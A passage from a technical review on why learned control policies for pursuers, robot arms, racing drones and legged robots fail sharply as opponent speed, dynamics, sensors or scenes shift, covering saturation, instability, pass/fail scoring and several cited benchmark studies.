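### Actuators at their maximum

Every actuator has a maximum, so the correction is the smaller of k·x and a limit u_max. With a gain of 10 per second and a limit of 4 m/s, the controller reaches the limit at an error of 40 cm. At 80 cm the correction is still 4 m/s, so the effective gain has halved.

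The consequences of instability depend on the vehicle. For the integrator with the delayed controller, saturation provides some protection. After the error crosses zero, the controller can push the wrong way for at most τ seconds at no more than u_max, so the overshoot cannot exceed u_max·τ. With a delay of 0.167 seconds, just inside the unstable range, the swings stay within 67 cm, so a pursuer with a capture radius of 1 m might still succeed.

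Saturation is much more dangerous when errors grow if left uncorrected, as the lean of a balancing robot does. Suppose an error x grows at a rate of a·x, and the actuators can reduce it at a rate of at most u_max. Recovery is possible only while x is below u_max/a. With a = 2 per second and u_max = 4 m/s, the boundary is at 2 m. From 1.9 m, full correction brings the error back to zero in 1.5 seconds. From 2.1 m, the error keeps growing despite full correction and reaches 7.5 m after two seconds.

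The 2 m boundary is a physical limit for this vehicle, but a poor policy can reach it from smaller disturbances. If the policy reacts 0.2 seconds late, the error has already grown by half when the correction begins. The policy can then recover only from disturbances below about 1.34 m, while one that reacts at once can recover from any below 2 m.

Saturation can also damage a policy during training. *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) studies simulated robot arms that learn to work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. The usual way to speed up the demonstrations is to merge consecutive movements into one command. The arm can move at most 5 cm along each axis in one control period, so if two 4 cm movements become one 8 cm command, it moves only 5 cm. The policy learns from data in which the arm moved the full 8 cm,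 so in use the arm ends up in a different position from the one in the data.

On a task that involves moving a can to the correct compartment, the policy succeeded 92% of the time at the original speed.

| Speed-up of the demonstrations | Commands beyond the arm's limit | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 30% | 87% |
| 2 times | 60% | 60% |
| 3 times | 72% | 1% |

Li and colleagues then merged movements only where their sum stayed within the limit. The new policy succeeded 96% of the time and averaged 85 steps in its successful rollouts, compared with 83 for the policy trained at double speed. The arm could therefore work at nearly that pace, and much of the collapse came from the training data. The share of impossible commands doesn't fully explain the collapse, because versions with the same share and the same overall speed-up still differed by up to nine points, depending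 on where in the task the impossible commands fell.

### A pass mark on a continuous outcome

Under pass/fail scoring, the success rate drops more abruptly as the mean miss distance grows if the miss distance varies little from run to run. Suppose an interceptor's miss distance follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and it succeeds within a capture radius c. Its success rate is then Φ((c − m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.1 m and c is 1 m, raising the mean miss from 0.8 to 1.2 m cuts the success rate from 98% to 2%. The rate falls from 90% to 10% over 2.56σ, or 26 cm of mean miss distance. If σ is 0.3 m instead, the same rise from 0.8 to 1.2 m cuts the success rate only from 75% to 25%.

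*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that any pass rate can likewise change sharply even if the distribution of the underlying score changes smoothly.

The best-known version of the argument concerns language models. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities" on tasks where small models fail almost completely and larger ones suddenly succeed. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates these jumps. If a model gets each token (a short piece of text, such as a digit) right with probability p, and an answer counts only when all L tokens are right, accuracy is about p^L. This is the same compounding formula as before, and it again assumes independence, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. For a 20-token answer, raising p from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts accuracy from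 1% to 36%, while the expected number of wrong tokens falls from four to one.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make improvement look sudden, using the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems. The sudden improvement became smooth when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong digits. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. The paper also deliberately produced apparent emergence in image-processing networks by choosing a sharp enough metric.

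A coarse metric can create a jump, but later work found that some jumps remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the correct answer and by the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error. Performance still began to improve only after the models' general prediction error had fallen below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed and found that their scores still fell into separate clusters under a continuous metric. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticizes the statistic used in the BIG-Bench analysis because it would not count scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from successively larger models as emergence.

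For a pursuer or a moving robot, the task itself sets the threshold for success, so the cliff in outcomes is real even if its cause is a gradual decline in control. A car that misses a pedestrian by 10 cm has avoided a collision, and the reach of an explosive charge determines what counts as a hit. The metric of Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, was a researcher's choice, and partly correct arithmetic may deserve partial credit. Their argument about metrics is still useful for diagnosis. In the interceptor example, the capture rate stays above 99% as the mean miss grows from 0.5 to 0.7 m, but the miss distances already show how quickly the policy is approaching the capture radius.

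*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) gives a condition under which a controller's expected performance cannot fall abruptly when the disturbances it meets change. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the disturbances, and the distribution of disturbances shifts by at most ρ in Wasserstein distance (a measure of distance between probability distributions), the expected loss rises by at most Lρ. The guarantee does not apply to a pass/fail loss, which jumps at the pass mark and so has no finite L. A continuous loss such as miss distance can satisfy the condition, but L depends on how strongly the controlled system amplifies disturbances. Near instability, L can be so large that the guarantee has no practical value.

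### Telling the mechanisms apart

Each mechanism predicts that a different change will move the threshold, and that the recordings of failed rollouts will look different.

| Mechanism | Change that should move the threshold | What recordings should show |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | Length of the rollout | Fatal mistakes at scattered times |
| Loss of stability | Delay or gain | Errors that grow by a steady factor, often as an oscillation |
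| Saturation | Maximum actuator output | Commands at the maximum while the error grows |
| Pass/fail scoring | Pass mark | Miss distance that rises gradually across the threshold |

The timing of failures helps distinguish independent errors from instability. If every step has an independent probability ε of 0.1% of causing failure, success is 90% after 100 steps, 82% after 200 and 67% after 400, and the surviving rollouts fail at a constant rate. If errors instead grow by 4% per step, a rollout that starts with an error of 1 mm passes a failure threshold of 1 m at about step 176, and one that starts with 2 mm passes it at about step 158. Failures then occur close together, and a 100-step test would find none.

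A scoring effect is the easiest to check because testers can re-score old rollouts. If the mean miss grows by 10 cm for each extra metre per second of target speed, widening the radius from 1 to 1.2 m should raise the threshold by 2 m/s. If the failed rollouts missed by tens of metres, a wider radius will change almost nothing, and the flying itself must have failed. To check for delay or saturation, testers can add a few milliseconds of lag in software or raise the actuator limit in the simulator and see whether the threshold moves as predicted.

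In a test of this kind, Li and colleagues repeated simulated rollouts from the same starting conditions, scaled the policy's commands during a random window of 16 steps, and recorded how far the arm strayed from its path. The success rate stayed near its normal level up to a deviation of 40 to 90 mm, depending on the task and policy. Beyond that it dropped to between 15% and 40% and stayed there however much further the arm strayed. This plateau is consistent with the arm leaving the region that the training data cover and then having a fixed chance of returning. If accumulating errors were the cause, the success rate should have kept falling as the deviation grew.

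The shape of the success curve is weaker evidence. Song and Cai expect accumulated errors to make language-model agents decline gradually, and they attribute a drop over a narrow range to something more than accumulated errors. But accumulated errors can also produce a narrow drop if the error rate per step rises tenfold over a small change in conditions, so testers need to measure that rate on both sides of the threshold.

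## Experiments that vary the opponent's speed

Testers can measure a success curve by freezing a trained policy, running many rollouts at each of several opponent speeds and recording how often the policy succeeds. The curve's resolution depends mainly on the gap between neighbouring speeds. If success is above 90% at one speed and below 10% at the next, the drop from 90% to 10% happens within that gap, but it could take up nearly all of the gap or only a hundredth of it. To estimate the slope, testers need intermediate success rates at several speeds. The number of rollouts at each speed matters less, as long as it isn't tiny. The standard error of a 50% success rate is 5 percentage points with 100 rollouts and 22 points with five.

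Researchers who study learned pursuit have mostly varied speed to compare algorithms, not to look for cliffs. They often test widely spaced speeds, and some report capture times or rewards instead of success rates.

### Three slow pursuers on a surface without edges

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a Cornell University thesis by Grupen (2023), contains one of the widest sweeps of opponent speed. Three pursuers chase one evader in simulation, and all four can turn instantly. A fixed formula steers the evader away from the pursuers and towards the widest gap between them, giving more weight to nearby pursuers. The playing area is a torus, meaning that it wraps around, so a player who leaves on the right re-enters on the left.

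Grupen tested four teams of pursuers, lowering their speed from 1.2 times the evader's to 0.4 times in steps of 0.1, with 100 test rollouts at each speed and results averaged over five random seeds. Two teams were scripted. The greedy pursuers each headed straight for the evader, and the pincer pursuers used knowledge of the evader's formula to encircle it. The other two teams learned by reinforcement learning. Each pursuer in one team could see only itself and the evader, while those in the other could also see their teammates.

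| Pursuer speed (evader = 1) | Speed ratio | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.0 | Below 1.00 | All four teams usually catch the evader |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | The greedy team's success drops off |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | The pincer team and the learned team without sight of teammates fail |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | Only the learned team with full sight succeeds |

Two of the teams appear to fail between the tested pursuer speeds of 0.9 and 0.8. The encirclement limit for three pursuers on an open plane falls in the same range, at a speed ratio of 1.155, or a pursuer speed of 0.87. However, the two teams had not reached the physical limit, because the fourth team caught the same evader in the same arena with much slower pursuers. The failures may not even coincide with the encirclement limit, because one passage of the thesis puts them at 0.8 but a figure caption puts them below 0.8, which would place the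 drop between ratios of 1.25 and 1.43.

The limit for an open plane does not apply on a torus. An evader that runs straight ahead keeps coming back around, so even a very slow pursuer can move to its route and wait. The evader has to keep swerving to survive, and whether this works depends on the capture radius, the size of the arena and the time allowed. Grupen's evader reacts only to the pursuers' current positions and never plans ahead. A capture at a ratio of 2.0 therefore shows that three pursuers can catch this evader at that speed, though a cleverer one might still escape.

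Comparing the two learned teams is more informative about policy limits, since they used the same algorithm but differed in whether the pursuers could see one another. Pursuers that could not see their teammates each settled into a fixed role and captured the evader from the same angle every time. This worked while the pursuers were at least as fast as the evader. Pursuers that could see one another also had preferred angles, but adjusted them during the chase. Grupen measured this adjustment as the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's next action, which is zero when the two are independent. It rose as the pursuers became slower and reached 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 bits for the other teams.

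Grupen ran a separate training session at each speed, starting with the networks from the session before, so the curve in the thesis appears to join policies retrained for each speed. It does not show how a single frozen policy copes with a faster evader, and a policy trained only at equal speed might fail much sooner. The result also depended on retraining gradually. When Grupen trained pursuers from scratch at 0.7 of the evader's speed, they never caught the evader and so never received a reward to learn from, even though capture was physically possible at that speed.

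Even steps in pursuer speed produce uneven steps in the speed ratio. Lowering the speed from 1.0 to 0.9 raises the ratio by 0.11, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raises it by 0.5. The best team's threshold must lie beyond 2.0, the highest ratio at which the thesis reports success. The only test point beyond that is 2.5, so the results can't distinguish a sudden collapse from a steady decline between the two ratios.

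### Predators and prey in a walled arena

In *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multiagent reinforcement learning* (2018), Barton, Waytowich and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory tested three learned predators against a faster prey. The prey, which also learned during training, had a top speed 25% higher than the predators' and a maximum acceleration 33% higher. The speed ratio of 1.25 is again above the limit of 1.155 for three pursuers on an open plane, but walls enclosed this arena.

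Barton and colleagues compared the learned predators with two scripted teams, one that chased the prey independently and one whose members also pushed and pulled on one another as if joined by springs. After 100,000 training episodes, they tested each team in ten episodes of 2,000 steps. Predators scored each time they touched the prey, and the episode continued. On the paper's log-scaled measure of reward, the learned team averaged 13.7, the spring team 4.3 and the independent chasers 1.9.

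To check whether the learned predators were cooperating, the researchers then replaced one predator's behaviour with the motion of a double pendulum, which ignored the prey, and measured how much this influenced the others. The spring team responded strongly. The learned team responded barely more than the independent chasers did, although it had made many more contacts. Predators can therefore perform well at speed ratios above 1.155 without much sign of coordination. The walls are a likely reason, because they cut off escape routes.

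Barton and colleagues tested only one speed, so their results don't show how performance changes with speed. They counted contacts rather than captures, so they have no success rate even at that speed.

A later study from the same laboratory, *Emergent reinforcement learning behaviors through novel testing conditions* (Zaroukian, Basak and colleagues, 2021), trained a prey against three slower predators and tested it against three faster ones. The test predators followed a script that sent each one toward the nearest point where it could meet the prey if the prey kept its current velocity.

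The prey often did very well, but its performance varied widely, and its starting position and velocity explained little of the variation. Successful prey soon began to circle the arena, while less successful prey often ended up in a corner and doubled back into the predators. Zaroukian and colleagues found signs that the prey began circling when it came close to the centre of the arena.

This split affects how to read a success curve. If a policy survives when it circles and dies when it doesn't, a small change in conditions can sharply lower the success rate by making circling rarer, even though neither behaviour has changed. An average over rollouts would hide this. The experiment cannot show how speed alone affects how often the policy circles, because the predators changed speed and strategy together.

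### An evader with somewhere to go

In *Learning Multi-Pursuit Evasion for Safe Targeted Navigation of Drones*, Xiao and Feroskhan (2023) trained a simulated "runner" drone to reach a box in a room measuring 5 by 5 by 3 metres while two chasers tried to collide with it. The runner and chasers trained in alternating phases, each side against the other's most recent policy. All three drones had a top speed of 1 m/s during training.

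Xiao and Feroskhan kept the chasers at 1 m/s and varied the runner's top speed between 0.5 and 3 m/s. They simulated 1,000 flights at each setting and found that a faster runner could outmanoeuvre the chasers, even when they started between it and the box. The standard error with 1,000 flights is at most 1.6 percentage points, so the narrowest transition the curve can reveal is limited only by the spacing of the speeds tested.

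The geometry of the task suggests that the chaser's success should fall gradually as the runner gets faster. In separate tests at equal speed, the runner started about 3.5 metres from the box. Ignoring acceleration, a chaser moving at 1 m/s can beat a 1 m/s runner to the box from up to 3.5 metres away, but it has to start within 1.2 metres to beat a runner flying at 3 m/s. Random starting positions would therefore spread the decline over a wide range of speeds, as they do for a pursuer with a time limit.

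In those tests, the runner reached the box in only 37.1% of 500 flights. If its success rises steadily with speed, its 50% threshold lies above a speed ratio of 1. But the figure depends heavily on the chasers' policy:

| Chasers' policy | Runner trained in alternating phases | Runner trained only against direct pursuit | Scripted runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 95.1% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
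| Direct pursuit | 44.1% | 30.3% | 67.1% |
| Trained in alternating phases | 37.1% | 3.2% | 31.8% |

The scripted runner moves as if the box attracted it and the chasers repelled it. Its success rate falls by more than half when trained chasers replace those that simply fly at it, even though every drone's top speed stays the same. The runner trained only against direct pursuit loses nine-tenths of its successes after the same replacement. A curve of success against speed therefore describes a specific pair of policies, and replacing one of them can affect success as much as a large change in speed.

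### A car that gains little from extra speed

Gonultas and Isler (2024), in *Learning to Play Pursuit-Evasion with Dynamic and Sensor Constraints*, simulated a car-like pursuer in an arena 20 metres square. The car could drive at up to 2.5 m/s, accelerate or brake at 2 m/s² and see 7.5 metres ahead within a 90-degree wedge. The evader could accelerate in any direction, with a top speed of 2 m/s along each axis, or 0.8 times the car's top speed. If the simulator limits each axis separately, as the description implies, the evader can reach 2.83 m/s diagonally, which is faster than the car.

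The pursuer and evader learned by playing each other. Gonultas and Isler then ran 250 test rollouts for each pairing at the training speeds. For comparison, they included a scripted pursuer that drove straight at the evader.

| Evader | Caught by scripted pursuer | Caught by learned pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 77% | 96% |
| Flees when it sees the pursuer | 30% | 63% |
| Runs from corner to corner | 33% | 62% |
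| Learned | 1% | 58% |

The learned pursuer caught the learned evader in more than half the rollouts, using the same car as the scripted pursuer. A tester with only the scripted pursuer might have concluded that catching the evader was physically impossible with that car.

Gonultas and Isler then varied each player's top speed without retraining either policy. A faster pursuer gained little above 4 m/s, which they attribute to the size of the arena, the limits on braking and the short sensor range. The distances involved support this explanation. The car needs 4 metres to stop from 4 m/s and 6.25 metres from 5 m/s, which is nearly the full range of its sensors. It also needs 4 metres to reach 4 m/s from a standstill, so accelerating to that speed and stopping takes up 8 of the arena's 20 metres.

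These physical constraints may not be the whole explanation. The policy had never driven faster than 2.5 m/s, and a policy with practice at higher speeds might have learned when to brake. Retraining at 5 m/s would separate the two causes.

The evader gained rapidly from extra speed until it became faster than the pursuer's usual 2.5 m/s, and then the gains ended. Equal speed is also the limit for a single pursuer on an open plane, but here the captures continued at least partly because of the evader's policy. It had learned to hide near corners and move only when the pursuer came to check, so it sometimes trapped itself and lost to a pursuer that it could easily have outrun.

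The sweep reports the average time to capture, counting an escape as the full time limit, so it cannot distinguish a cliff, where captures drop sharply, from a general slowing of the chase. For example, the learned pursuer averaged 0.54 of the limit against the fleeing evader at normal speed. Escapes in 37% of the rollouts contributed 0.37 to that average, so the successful chases took only about 27% of the limit on average. A pursuer that always succeeded but took twice as long would also average 0.54.

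### Slower pursuers among obstacles

Obstacles give slow pursuers places to hide. In *AMBUSH*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) built a planner that sends some pursuers to wait behind corners while others drive the evader towards them. The pursuers know the whole map and the evader's position, but the evader detects a pursuer only within a limited line of sight. The planner searches through role assignments, and a neural network guides the search towards promising ones.

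Chen and colleagues varied the speed ratio from 1.2 to 2.0 and compared the planner with several other methods, including a policy trained by reinforcement learning at a ratio of 1.6. The planner caught the evader in every rollout. The learned policy succeeded in 70% of rollouts at ratios below 1.6 and in 40% at ratios above 1.8. Since the planner always succeeded with the same pursuers against the same kind of evader, it was still physically possible to catch that evader at the ratios where the learned policy did worse.

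It is much less clear whether this is a cliff. Each setting had only five rollouts with different starting positions, so a single capture changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. If the 70% comes from seven captures in ten rollouts and the 40% from two in five, two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in roughly a third of comparisons by chance alone. The reported speed ratios are 0.2 apart, which would be close enough to find a broad slope if each ratio had a few hundred rollouts.

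The planner's perfect score is better established because it holds at every speed ratio, but it also depended on the opponent. In another test, human players controlled the evader. The planner caught them in 60% of rollouts when they could see only the evader's surroundings. When they could see the entire map, it caught them in 40% of rollouts at a speed ratio of 1.2, 20% at 1.6 and none at 2.0. With five rollouts per setting, these figures would mean two captures, one and none. The samples are small, but the results suggest that the planner's apparently flat curve depended on the evader not seeing the ambush.

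The team also varied the capture range between 0.4 and 0.8 metres, which helps to show whether failures were near misses. Doubling the range raised the success rates of three non-learned methods by 25 to 60 percentage points, so many of their failures were probably near misses. Chen and colleagues give inconsistent evidence about the learned policy. They list it among the methods sensitive to capture range, but also report that a policy trained at 0.8 metres did almost as well at 0.4. If the second statement is right, a smaller capture range makes little difference to the learned policy, and its decline at high speed probably isn't due to how captures are scored.

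### Proportional navigation and fair comparisons

The simplest baseline for a learned pursuer is pure pursuit, which heads for the target's present position. A stronger one is proportional navigation, a guidance law that engineers have long used in missiles. It relies on a fact familiar to sailors: two vessels are on a collision course if the distance between them shrinks while the bearing from one to the other stays constant. The law turns the pursuer whenever the bearing changes. Its sideways acceleration is

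a = N·V·(dθ/dt),

where V is the speed at which the two are closing, dθ/dt is the rate at which the bearing rotates, and N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5.

Suppose a pursuer flies at 10 m/s and a target 100 metres ahead crosses its path at a right angle. If the target flies at 6 m/s, a pursuer already on a collision course meets it after 12.5 seconds. Pure pursuit takes 15.6 seconds because the pursuer keeps aiming at the target's current position. With a time limit of 14 seconds, the collision course succeeds against targets flying at up to 7.0 m/s, and pure pursuit only up to 5.3 m/s. Beating pure pursuit is therefore weak evidence for a learned policy if proportional navigation would also have beaten pure pursuit.

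Proportional navigation is weak against a target that keeps turning. In the standard simplified analysis, a pursuer facing a target with constant sideways acceleration needs N/(N − 2) times that acceleration by the end of the chase, which is three times as much for N = 3 and 1.67 times for N = 5. If both have the same maximum acceleration, the pursuer reaches its limit first and may miss, even if the target is no faster than one that flies straight.

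*Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026) studies this situation with two simulated quadcopters in a closed arena. They have identical capabilities, and one carries a net. The networks control thrust and rotation directly, so they can use nearly all of the aircraft's capabilities. Gavin and colleagues compare the learned pursuer with pure pursuit and a version of proportional navigation adapted to manoeuvring multi-rotor drones, and report that it outperforms both against agile targets. This agrees with the results of van Hamersveld and colleagues for their fixed-wing interceptor.

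Gavin and colleagues keep the speed ratio at 1 throughout. At that ratio, a pursuer on an open plane could not force a capture. The arena makes captures possible, and the training rules also help the pursuer by penalising only the evader for entering a buffer zone along the walls. Their catch rates therefore have no direct counterpart in the theory of open-plane pursuit.

To show what learning adds, a comparison has to give the learned and classical pursuers the same top speed and acceleration. Suppose a learned pursuer flies at 10 m/s, a classical one flies at 4 m/s, and both chase an evader that flies at 5 m/s. The ratio of evader speed to pursuer speed is 0.5 for the learned pursuer and 1.25 for the classical one, which is well above the limit for a single pursuer on an open plane. If the learned pursuer caught the evader in 90% of trials and the classical one in 20%, most of that gap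 would come from the difference in speed. Testing both guidance methods at several matched speeds is better still, because testers can then compare capture rates across the whole range.

### When a slower target can be harder to catch

For a perfect pursuer, a slower opponent is never harder to catch, because a faster opponent could always choose to fly slowly. But a learned policy may handle the speeds it has practised and fail at lower ones, so that its success rate rises with opponent speed before it falls.

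A hovering drone is the slowest possible opponent, with a speed ratio of zero. Any pursuer that can fly to a given point can catch it, so a failure against it is always a policy limit. Yet a pursuer trained against an agile evader may have little practice with a stationary target. It may have learned to aim well ahead of the target, or to arrive fast and turn with it at the last moment, and either habit could carry the net past a hovering drone. Gavin and colleagues include a hovering evader among their test opponents, along with a scripted one that flees from the pursuer and the walls.

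Their training history shows how such a gap could arise. At first the evader flew predictably, and the pursuer found a quick way to catch it. The evader then learned to dodge, and the pursuer's reward collapsed, recovering only when the pursuer found a different strategy. This cycle repeated several times. Each new strategy only had to work against the current evader, so the training did not reward the pursuer for staying able to catch an earlier, slower one.

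In a follow-up paper, *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) addressed this problem by training teams of pursuers with a store of earlier opponents. Half of the training episodes used the evader's latest policy, and the other half drew from the store, favouring evaders that were still difficult for the pursuers. They report that this produced policies more robust to different opponent strategies. They evaluated each pairing of policies over 10,000 episodes, enough to measure a success rate to within about a percentage point. The pursuers and the evader again had identical capabilities, so these evaluations compared different opponents at only one speed ratio.

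The *AMBUSH* sweep may show the same irregularity in a planner. Its average capture time fell from 20.4 seconds at a speed ratio of 1.2 to 15.9 seconds at 1.8, then rose to 18.3 seconds at 2.0. Chen and colleagues explain that a moderately faster evader runs into the trap sooner, while a very fast one can get out again. This is plausible, but five rollouts per setting are too few to confirm it, given standard deviations of up to 5.4 seconds. The success rate stayed at 100% throughout.

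If success drops at low speeds, the operating envelope has a lower limit as well as an upper one. An opponent could easily exploit this, because almost any multi-rotor drone can slow down or hover. Testers who test only at the training speed and above would miss the weakness.

### Tests with real vehicles

Researchers have run several of these policies on real vehicles, which shows that they can work outside the simulator. Gavin and colleagues demonstrated theirs on agile drones in an indoor flight arena, using a scaled-down version of the simulated task.

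Xiao and Feroskhan transferred their trained runner and chasers to three identical small quadcopters without further training. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the drones and the box. They varied where the chasers started relative to the runner and plotted the runner's success at those positions as a heat map. The map shows how starting geometry affects the failure boundary, but not how speed does.

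Chen and colleagues used wheeled robots in a 5-metre-square arena, with three planner-controlled pursuers at 0.1 m/s and an evader at 0.16 m/s, a speed ratio of 1.6. The pursuers caught an autonomous evader after 14.7 seconds, and one driven remotely by a human with only a limited first-person view after 12.85 seconds. An operator who could see the whole arena avoided capture for the full 60 seconds. As in the simulations, the outcome at a fixed speed depended on what the evader could see.

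Gonultas and Isler put their learned pursuer on a robotic car and had a person drive a smaller, nimbler one as the evader. They gave the pursuer the evader's position at all times because the area was too small for the simulated sensor limits to matter, which made the task easier in one respect. They also added noise to the policy's inputs and outputs for robustness. The paper presents two example chases.

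Testing real vehicles at ten speeds, with 100 three-minute runs at each speed, would take 50 hours. If a threshold has already been found in simulation, a laboratory could instead test the vehicles only at speeds just below and just above it, which would show whether performance drops in roughly the same place.

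## Experiments that shift dynamics, sensors and scenes

Opponent speed is a single number, but physics, sensors and scenes can change in many ways. Most published tests compare a policy's normal score with its score under a few large changes. They show which changes lower the score but rarely measure how success varies with the size of a change.

### Robot arms in rearranged scenes

Many recent robot arms run on vision-language-action models. These models start from a network trained on images and text, then learn from demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these models on the LIBERO tasks, changing one aspect of the scene at a time. The table gives the success rates of three models and the average drop across all ten.

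| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA | Average loss, ten policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% | 95.2% | |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7% | 15.8% | 4.3% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% | 50.3% | 60 points |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% | 25.3% | 40 points |
| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% | 34.3% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% | 59.1% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% | 71.8% | 25 points |
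| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% | 80.0% | 23 points |

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, but only some are. They turned the camera in place by 2 to 10 degrees, but also moved it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or back to as much as twice its normal distance. Their scores, like those from IndustrialVLA-Bench, average over small and large changes.

LIBERO-Plus sorts its tasks into five levels of difficulty, but Fei and colleagues assigned the levels by how often four of the policies succeeded, so a decline from one level to the next is built in. The benchmark contains 1,599 camera variants with known settings, so anyone with the raw results could plot success against camera angle.

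*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a success curve by moving the target object increasingly far from its usual position. The policies OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 all score above 90% on the standard tasks. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the displacement passed 0.2 units, and for π0.5 at roughly 0.4. In a separate test with altered object positions on one group of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

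Zhou and colleagues blame memorisation. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the arm still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood, and when they put a can of soup there, the arm picked up the soup. Memorisation would explain a sharp drop in success, because an arm that always reaches for the same spot succeeds only while the object is within the gripper's opening. But if a unit is a metre, as is usual in this kind of simulator, memorisation can't be the whole explanation. The gripper opens only a few centimetres, so a purely memorised grasp would fail long before the object had moved 20 centimetres.

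New wording lowers the policies' success relatively little, because some of them barely use the instruction. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks as it did with the instruction. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm often fetched the original object instead. Zhou and colleagues saw an arm pick up the salad dressing in response to a string of random letters. Their paper describes the policies as severely sensitive to ordinary rewording in one place and as apparently stable in another.

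Newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus overall, but many still score much lower under certain shifts. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports an average of 85.1%. Giving the policy a structured demonstration of the task as an extra input raised its score under new camera viewpoints by 23.5 points over a comparable model, but by only 0.1 points when the objects had moved, because the demonstration then showed the wrong positions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a policy called ABot-M0 scored 94.9% under new lighting, but 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% from a new starting pose. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scored 96.2% from a new starting pose, but 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a new layout.

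*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has the most lopsided result. Changes in lighting, background and image noise each lowered its policy's success rate by less than 2 percentage points, while moving the camera lowered it by 78.8 points, to 9.8%. Testing only the first three changes would have shown little drop in success.

These failures come from the policies, not the tasks. On the final version of LIBERO-Plus, π0 succeeded in 6.0% of the tasks with a new starting pose, but the ΔWAM policy succeeded in 96.2%, so nearly all of them are possible. Nearly all the tasks with moved cameras are possible too, since a version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 92.8% of them, up from 55.6%, after Fei and colleagues retrained it on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. The retraining raised its success with new starting poses only from 21.7%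 to 30.3%.

### Racing drones on unfamiliar tracks

Reinforcement learning has produced drones that beat human champions on a track used in training. On a new track, the same drones often crash before completing a lap, although human pilots, including non-experts, can usually complete one on their first attempt. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in simulation that policies trained on a single track completed 0.0% of their attempts on unseen tracks (*Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*).

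In one of their tests, the drone crashed even though the flying had not become harder. They added a gate to a familiar track, directly on the path the drone already flew, so it could have passed through by flying as before. But the policy's inputs include the relative positions of the next two gates, and the extra gate changed those values.

To address this, Green and colleagues train one policy on many tracks at once. A generator draws a smooth curve through random points and places gates along it, so that every track is flyable. When the policy stops improving on a track, the training program replaces that track with a new one. The generalist policy completed 69.8% of its attempts on unseen tracks. An earlier generalist from *Environment as Policy* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) completed 2.4%, even though Green and colleagues had capped its thrust to help it.

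That low figure is partly due to the choice of tracks. In the same study, the earlier generalist completed three of the four human-designed tracks in simulation.

| Track | Single-track specialist | 2026 generalist | 2024 generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 2.55 s | 2.94 s | 4.75 s |
| BigS | 4.10 s | 4.51 s | 7.51 s |
| Kidney | 2.34 s | 3.20 s | 4.94 s |
| SplitS | 4.70 s | 5.14 s | crash |

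Green and colleagues report that the specialists needed 14.5% less time on average than the generalist. Relative to the specialists' times, the generalist needed 18% more, ranging from 9% on SplitS to 37% on Kidney. A real drone flown by the generalist completed all four tracks, with lap times 6.6% longer than in simulation.

Flying from camera images slows the agent more. A vision-based version succeeded almost as often (60.8%) but scored only about a third as high on the paper's combined measure, success rate divided by lap time. This suggests its laps took more than twice as long.

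It is still unclear whether the specialists' failure is a cliff in the strict sense, because no single number measures how much a new track differs from an old one. Testers could settle this by moving one gate from its original position a few centimetres at a time.

### Heavier bodies, weaker motors and failed sensors

Changes to a robot's body or the ground under it can produce a much gentler decline. Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, trained a simulated four-legged robot under normal physics and froze its policy. A tenth of the way through each rollout, they changed motor strength, mass or friction. They tested six severities of each change, with 30 rollouts per severity. They also tested the frozen policy with a residual, a correction that a second learner adds to each motor command and keeps adjusting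 during the rollout. The correction has a size limit, and the system weakens any part of it that opposes the policy's command.

The main measure was the number of steps the robot took to regain half the reward it had lost. With 15% more mass, the residual cut this from 1,950 steps to 168. In sweeps on four kinds of robot, performance declined gradually over most of the range and worsened most near the largest changes.

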